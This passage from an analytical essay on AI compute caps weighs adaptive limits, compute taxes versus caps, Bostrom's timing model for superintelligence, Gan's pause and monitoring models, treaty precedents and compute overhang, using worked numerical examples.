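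How much training it takes to learn the answer also matters. Suppose governments allowed one supervised run, in a facility secure enough that a harmful jump would do only 300 in damage. The expected value would be 600 × 5% − 300 × 5% = 15, which is less than 27 but better than a permanent cap. So if training is the only way to learn, a cap with a narrow exemption for secure experiments is better than one that allows none, as long as the security works. If it fails, the run carries the same risk as having no cap, and its expected value is −20.

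### Limits that change as people learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator and a firm that decide how far to scale up a technology nobody fully understands. They learn about the technology by scaling it up, but they cannot reverse that step. They may also learn by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear, but waiting postpones the gains.

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows. That level becomes the firm's upper limit, and the regulator revises it as new information arrives. The firm may scale up more slowly without penalty.

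The limit works because the developer will go ahead at a lower chance of a gain than society should accept. In the earlier example, society stood to gain 10 or lose 12, and the developer bore only half of any loss. Society should go ahead only if the chance of a gain is above 55 percent, but the developer wants to go ahead above 38 percent. A developer that holds back on its own has probably learned something bad, and the regulator has no reason to push it.

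Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee of any rule, including taxes and fixed caps, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favors gains over losses. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. The result still holds if safeguards can make a harmful technology safe over time.

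The proof assumes a single firm that knows at least as much as the regulator, a technology that is either good or bad at every scale, and a regulator that can observe how far the firm has gone and stop it there. Some of these assumptions fit AI badly, because developers race each other and the same model can be good for some uses and bad for others. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee also may not be the best on average.

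Unlike an adaptive speed limit, a fixed FLOP limit doesn't change with new evidence. A tenfold increase in compute barely changes the level of the technology while returns are flat, so a limit on that level might allow it, but the same increase could go far beyond that limit if returns recover. The result therefore supports rules that governments revise on new evidence, such as test results and loss measurements, but it doesn't support using flat returns to justify a cap.

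### Would a tax on compute be safer than a cap?

Governments could tax training compute instead of capping it. Economists compare the two using an analysis Martin Weitzman published in 1974. Under a tax, the government fixes the price and developers decide how much to train, whereas under a cap it fixes the quantity. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, both could produce the same result, but when it misjudges the benefits, they produce different errors.

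Marginal benefit is the gain from one more unit of compute, and marginal harm is the damage that unit would do. Suppose the marginal benefit turns out to be 10 higher than the government expected, so developers should train somewhat more than planned. The table compares the losses in two cases, each measured against the best possible response.

| | Benefit flat, harm steep | Benefit steep, harm flat |
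|---|---|---|
| Fall in marginal benefit with each unit | 1 | 4 |
| Rise in marginal harm with each unit | 4 | 1 |
| Best increase in training, in units | 2 | 2 |
| Increase under a tax | 10 | 2.5 |
| Increase under a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a tax | 160 | 0.6 |
| Loss under a cap | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, harm rises quickly with each unit of training, and developers who pay a tax respond to the higher benefit by training far too much, so the cap causes a much smaller loss. In the second case, developers train close to the right amount under the tax, and the cap is the worse choice.

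A flat curve of marginal benefits means that each unit of compute adds about as much benefit as the last. That could be a lot, so it is not the same as flat returns. If compute adds capability at a steady rate and that rate falls to a tenth of its value, both slopes in the table shrink by the same factor, so the better choice between a tax and a cap stays the same.

Weitzman's analysis favors a cap over a tax when a small gain in capability could bring a large jump in danger. If returns recovered unexpectedly, developers would pay a tax set for flat returns and keep training just when more training became dangerous, whereas a cap would still limit training. But this reason for preferring a cap disappears if benefits jump as readily as dangers.

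Gan applies the same contrast to rules for AI laboratories. A ceiling on monthly hazard fixes the danger, but the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the ceiling delays progress by up to 12 months if safety research works as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how developers divide their compute keeps the dates the same but lets the danger vary. A cap on training compute fixes neither the danger nor the dates, because better methods keep raising capability under it.

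### The people who die while society waits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that advocates of a pause tend to neglect the harm long delays would do. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from aging and disease. A safe superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

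The basic model counts only the interests of people alive today. They have 40 more years to live on average, and a successful launch of superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

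Governments can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for different rates of safety progress, meaning the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year:

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
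| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 20 percent and progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, waiting a year lowers the risk to 18 percent, which saves 2 people in 100. But 2.5 in 100 die of other causes during that year, and four-fifths of them, also 2 in 100, would have survived an immediate launch. The best wait is therefore only a few months. Discounting future years of life, or giving extra weight to the risk of dying soon, usually lengthens it, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

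Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs safety progress against other dangers to humanity that accumulate over time. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent from deploying AGI.

Bostrom's argument weighs against a compute cap only if larger training runs would bring superintelligence sooner. If returns are flat and stay flat, a cap doesn't delay any cures. If they might recover, both the benefit and the harm of a cap depend on the chance of a recovery. Suppose again that a jump is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that a year under a cap reveals which it is. In the harmful case, the wait saves each person 40 years of life. In the good case, 2.5 percent of people die before the launch and each miss 1,360 extra years, an average loss of 34 years across the whole population. Even with Bostrom's figures, waiting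 a year for a certain answer is barely worthwhile. Waiting two years isn't, and a permanent cap would be far worse than no cap.

These results depend heavily on whose lives count. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse considering only existing people as his overall view. If all future generations count too, very long delays can be right, since extinction would also prevent their lives. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for rushing toward superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

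Bostrom does favor pausing, but late, once a system capable of general intelligence exists. Safety research should advance fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He would therefore move quickly to that point and wait there, typically for months or a few years, before putting the system into wide use. Safety tests make the wait more valuable, since developers can launch early if the system passes and hold back if it fails. This is option value again, but the learning comes after training, so a cap on training would prevent it.

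In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better than a late one because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. A one-year pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. But if half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability grows, and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start becomes the tenth month. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

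A cap imposed while returns are flat is an early pause, during which researchers would study models much like today's. Much of what they learn should still apply if larger runs later produce more capable versions of the same kind of model. But if returns recover because someone invents a different kind of system, the pause would have been more useful after that system existed.

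## Does a lax cap make a stricter one easier, and what if it is lifted?

In most of the comparisons so far, the cap stays at one level. Governments could instead begin with a cap that stops few training runs and lower it later. The first cap's immediate effects would then matter less than whether it makes a stricter cap more likely and what happens if a later government removes it.

### What a lax cap would build

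Before governments can enforce a strict cap, they need a legal definition of a training run, a register of chips, trained inspectors and an agency with the authority to stop a run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips and place it in a declared facility. Developing chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely would take an estimated two to five more years. A government that started this work only after returns recovered could be unable to enforce a cap when it needed one.

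Larsen and Dean make this argument about their audited disclosures of how companies use compute. They say a later law will be faster to write and more workable if companies have already built and tested the process. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that without such work today, policymakers "will reach for a flawed version tomorrow". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with rules for American companies and extending them to other countries later. Pachocki also hopes that a first industry limit will lead to a series of them.

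The worked example gives a rough idea of how much this preparation must achieve. Under steep returns, a strict cap was worth 85 after enforcement costs. Suppose a lax cap costs 15 to enforce and stops nothing, but makes it more likely that governments have a strict cap in place when returns recover. If returns are certain to recover, the lax cap is worthwhile if it raises that likelihood by at least 18 percentage points. If the chance of recovery is only 20 percent, the lax cap would have to raise the likelihood by 88 points, which is hardly plausible. But if each point of capability brought ten times as much harm, 3 points would be enough.

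Having enforcement in place makes a cap easier to tighten, whether or not tightening is wise. If each point of capability brought only 10 units of harm, the later strict cap would be worth −115, and a lax cap that made it more likely would do damage.

Much of this system doesn't require a cap. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their agreement in which the United States and China begin by promising not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then notify each other of major training runs, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and test ways of verifying how chips are used. The ban on large runs comes only after that. Regulators could therefore build the register and train the inspectors with only a reporting threshold. A lax cap adds the power to refuse a run, and a chance for courts to rule on that power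 before much depends on it. These additions have some value whether returns are flat or steep, but they are a smaller achievement than building the whole system.

### Caps that fall as methods improve

A fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^27 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years, and a cap of 10^24 to 10^22 after a little over four. The draft lets anyone train below 10^22 without telling inspectors.

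Better methods also make cheating faster. Under the draft, an owner may keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could get the same result in 81 days. Enforcing a falling cap therefore requires either increasingly close surveillance of small clusters or restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues reluctantly choose the latter.

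Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, could each veto approval. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and the council would review the whole agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues value the requirement for consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also lets one country block any reduction that would last longer than 30 days.

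*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button". Governments would prepare hardware that enforces a ceiling on FLOP, systems for tracking chips and their buyers, and controls on exports and production. Together these would let governments stop training runs above a threshold, which an expert panel would revise regularly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a broad set of capability tests to adjust the threshold, but not to trigger the pause, since tests can miss unknown dangers. For example, if a new model matched the previous best score with 40 percent of the compute, the panel could lower the cap by 60 percent. They would add a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise. They also point to the European AI Act, which lets the Commission update the Act's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

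Lowering a cap over time offsets progress from other sources much better under steep returns than under flat ones. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability if returns are steep and 1 point if they are flat. If a new post-training method adds 3 points, regulators could offset the gain under steep returns by halving the cap. Under flat returns, they would have to cut it by a factor of 1,000, for example from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, because each reduction lowers capability so little.

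### Weak limits on pollution

Environmental law offers better evidence than AI policy on whether governments tighten weak limits, because some of those limits are decades old.

| | First limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Freeze on CFCs, then a cut of half by the late 1990s | Phase-out in rich countries by 2000, later moved up to 1996 |
| EU carbon market (2005) | More permits than emissions; price fell from about €30 a ton to a few cents | Cap falls 4.3 percent a year from 2024; price passed €100 in 2023 |
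| Carbon market of north-eastern US states (2009) | 188 million short tons a year, with emissions of about 126 million | 91 million in 2014, then 2.5 percent less each year to 2020 |

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Even its first version required real cuts. Evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone grew stronger soon after governments signed the treaty, and manufacturers developed substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

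The two carbon markets began with much looser caps. European governments lacked reliable data and handed out too many permits. When they published the first verified emissions in spring 2006, the permit price fell by more than half within weeks. Companies couldn't carry those permits into the next phase, which had a lower cap. But a recession then created a new surplus, which companies could keep. By 2013 it had reached about 2 billion permits, and the EU didn't begin withdrawing it through a reserve until 2019.

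In the American market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, cheap natural gas helped keep power plants' emissions a third below the first cap. A minimum price of around $1.90 kept the permits from becoming worthless. A review the states had scheduled for 2012 led them to cut the planned 2014 cap by 45 percent, bringing it close to actual emissions. They also lowered later caps to offset the permits companies had saved.

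These cases show that a lax limit can lead to a strict one, but that this can take years. The north-eastern states needed five, and the EU needed well over ten to get a lasting high price. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap will allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years.

Other weak limits stayed weak. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had already fallen by about a third after Soviet industry collapsed. Russia met the target without effort. Russia and Japan then declined targets for the second period, and Canada withdrew from the protocol. The amendment containing the new targets took effect on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

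Arms control has similar examples. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. No later treaty has lowered that cap, and the complete test ban that governments agreed on in 1996 has never entered into force. Governments have also never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they have adapted it through review conferences.

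### What does perfect compliance show?

Nearly every developer would obey a cap that stops nothing, and supporters could cite that compliance as proof that caps work. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against this inference in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* Some scholars had noticed that governments comply with most treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many of those treaties require only small changes from what governments would have done anyway.

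The depth of an agreement is how much it requires its members to change their behavior. A deeper agreement usually offers larger gains from cooperation, but also a larger reward for cheating while everyone else complies, so it needs stronger enforcement. Russia's compliance with Kyoto, for example, does not show how Russia would have responded to a target that required closing factories.

For compute caps, the warning applies most strongly under flat returns. If larger models are hardly better, a developer has little to gain from an illegal run, so even a poorly enforced cap could go unviolated. If returns recovered, the same run might be worth billions of dollars, and governments would learn only then whether inspections could deter or stop it. A period of flat returns is still a good time to build the inspection system.

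Shallow agreements can deepen, as the Montreal Protocol did, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom don't show otherwise. The protocol's enforcement fits their account. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join, and in 1990 rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

### Which limits tightened?

The limits that tightened were easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. The north-eastern states had scheduled a review before they knew they would need it, and European law divided the carbon market into phases with new caps. Under Kyoto, each country had to accept a new target. The draft AI agreement resembles Kyoto in that either of its leading powers can block a lower limit.

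Falling costs also helped, as companies found substitutes for CFCs and American power plants switched from coal to gas. The comparison is least encouraging for a lax compute cap on this point, because governments would want to tighten the cap when larger runs had become more valuable and more dangerous, and developers would then have more to lose from a lower cap than ever before. The environmental record therefore gives little support for adopting a lax cap under flat returns and tightening it once returns recover. It better supports a schedule of reductions that governments agree on in advance, while larger runs still seem to be worth little.

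Governments might accept the higher cost if they saw evidence of danger, as they did with ozone. But a ton of CFCs does about the same damage whatever year it is made, while a FLOP produces more capability each year. The ozone treaty would therefore have kept some of its effect even if governments had never amended it, but a compute cap gradually stops limiting capability unless they lower it, whether returns are flat or steep.

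A lax cap can also make a stricter one harder to pass. Voters may think the problem is solved, and companies that have planned their data centers around a limit will defend it. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on pretraining loss could crowd out other rules, but they judge that the advantage of having any real standard is most likely greater. That judgment is reasonable for a limit that slows someone down, but weaker for a cap that stops nothing, because such a cap offers the same false reassurance with less protection. A weak rule may also disappear before anyone tightens it, as the 2023 reporting threshold did when a new US president rescinded it.

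### What builds up under a cap

Critics also worry that unused compute or methods will build up under a cap and allow fast progress once it ends. This buildup is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how far leading developers could quickly scale up if governments let them. An overhang leads to a burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been without the cap. A cap could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival.

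Suppose a cap lasts two years while developers' stock of chips grows fourfold a year. If developers catch up fully, they will train with 16 times the compute as soon as the cap ends and immediately reach the capability they would have had without it. If they never catch up, progress will resume at its old pace and stay two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better after one of 10^27. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, and a cap delays all of this.

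The symmetry objection also applies to the overhang. In the worked example, 16 times the compute adds about 12 points of capability under steep returns but only 1.2 under flat returns. So a critic can't claim both that a cap would prevent little danger because extra compute adds little, and that the compute accumulated under it would cause a dangerous jump when the cap is lifted. Likewise, supporters who dismiss the rebound because returns are flat have to admit that the cap was holding back little.

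Better methods can upset this symmetry if they work well only in runs larger than the cap allows, because such methods accumulate unused under a cap on FLOP. A method that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third is equivalent to tripling the compute, which adds only half a point under flat returns, and developers could use it immediately under the cap.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of such a method. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might give the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

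Some new methods could also make the curve itself steeper at large scale. Returns would look flat under the cap, when developers could observe them only for the methods in use, but turn out to be steep with a new method once the cap ended. The 16-fold increase in compute might then add 12 points instead of 1.2. This is the only way a cap could seem to hold back almost nothing and still end in a large jump. Such a jump would bring both benefits and dangers, and society would have little time to prepare for either.

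Larsen and colleagues worry more about the unused methods that would build up under a limit on loss. Someone could leak or steal them, which would speed up other developers, and a company that broke the limit could return close to the old trend very quickly. They also note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. A limit on research compute, for example, leaves companies with chips they can later move back to research.

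### Starting a year late

Under Gan's learn-first policy, a developer repeats the full-speed path a year late with one eighth of its compute instead of half. This works because its total compute doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. If K(u) is the total compute u months into the 18-month scenario, a developer that starts a year late has 4 × K(u) at the same stage. To repeat the original research path, it needs

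1/8 × 4 × K(u) = 1/2 × K(u).

Gan calls this the replay identity. The developer reaches every milestone exactly one year late. The identity holds whether returns are flat or steep, because the developer uses as much research compute at every stage as it would have without the delay.

A developer in a hurry would go back to using half of its compute. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so the developer would get through the remaining stages much faster. The table shows what Gan's equations imply if the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause in all capability research.

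| Length of pause | Share of compute needed to repeat the original pace | Time to finish using half of all compute | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 18 months | none |
| 1 year | 1/8 | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 1/32 | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 1/128 | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

After a three-year pause, a developer at full effort would make 18 months of progress in less than four months. Gan writes in the paper on safety research that growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer reaches later levels when compute is more plentiful. Companies might buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause, which would make the rebound smaller, but the model leaves this out.

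The speed of the rebound, unlike the identity, depends on returns. If quadrupling research compute made research only 7 percent faster instead of doubling its speed, a one-year pause would shorten the remaining research from 18 months to 16.9, and the developer would finish almost 11 months late. Here the flat returns are to research compute. Returns to a single training run may not be equally flat, but flatness in either affects the overhang in the same way.

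### How long can two rivals keep a pause?

Growing compute can also make a pause harder to keep while it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Most of its initial progress would come from learning from the leader's work, which helps less as the gap narrows. But both countries' chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so a secret program would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it began after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The capability gap at the time of the breach is the same in each case, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

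In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than keeping the pause if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of exposing it in time.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for those inspections. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, so neither will spend more than that. At the assumed prices, 1.5 pays for inspections that would uncover a secret program after 18 months on average. They reach a 32 percent chance of success only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. That date changes a good deal with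 the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower matches the leader's compute but learns nothing from its work | never |

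Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control, so these dates are not forecasts. Even when the agreement can be supported, a secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time, and an open race is also a stable outcome. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still finish first, in month 39.6, although the follower would have passed it earlier.

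The example gives some support to preparing early. If a lax cap or a reporting rule halved the later cost of monitoring, the pause could last almost 13 months longer. This benefit is more specific than the hope that institutions will grow, but it depends on inspections getting cheaper with practice.

Flat returns could undermine the agreement or strengthen it, depending on whether they also shrink the money each country saves on development. If they cut both the gain from keeping the pause and the gain from cheating to a tenth, cheating would be as tempting as before relative to cooperation, but each country would be willing to spend only a tenth as much on monitoring. The leader would need 69 months to respond instead of 6.9, so the agreement would fail from the start. However, 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause is money saved on development. If that saving did not shrink,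 countries would gain more from cooperating than from cheating, and the agreement would need no monitoring. But they would then have little reason to race even without an agreement.

### Is the delay worth a faster rebound?

Larsen and colleagues answer the overhang objection by arguing that a rebound makes a slowdown harmful only if faster progress later takes away more time than the slowdown gained. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause adds 12 months at the start. If developers then return to full effort, the path takes 11.2 months instead of 18, a loss of 6.8 months. Researchers still gain 5.2 months overall.

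They might still prefer the later months. AI Impacts, like Bostrom, argues that time is more valuable for safety near the end. Counting only time, the pause is worthwhile unless a month near the end is worth more than about 1.8 months at the start. If more compute sped up research as little as it does in the flatter case above, a late month would have to be worth about 10 early ones for the pause not to be worthwhile. Flat returns to research compute therefore make the rebound a weak objection to pausing research, though capping only training runs doesn't pause research.

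Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Lifting a cap suddenly is one way to end up there, so AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or replacing the cap with audits of training runs that include safety tests. After the two-year cap in the earlier example, developers could train with 16 times as much compute as the law allowed. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year and governments raised the ceiling eightfold a year, the ceiling would catch up after four years. If the ceiling rose only fourfold a year, the gap would never close.

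Under flat returns, raising the cap this slowly gives up little benefit and adds little safety, unless a stored method makes larger runs suddenly worthwhile. At each step, governments could find out whether one does, at a scale only slightly above what developers have already tried. This works only if inspections continue while the cap rises. A court or new government that abolished the cap and the inspections together would release the stored compute and methods all at once.
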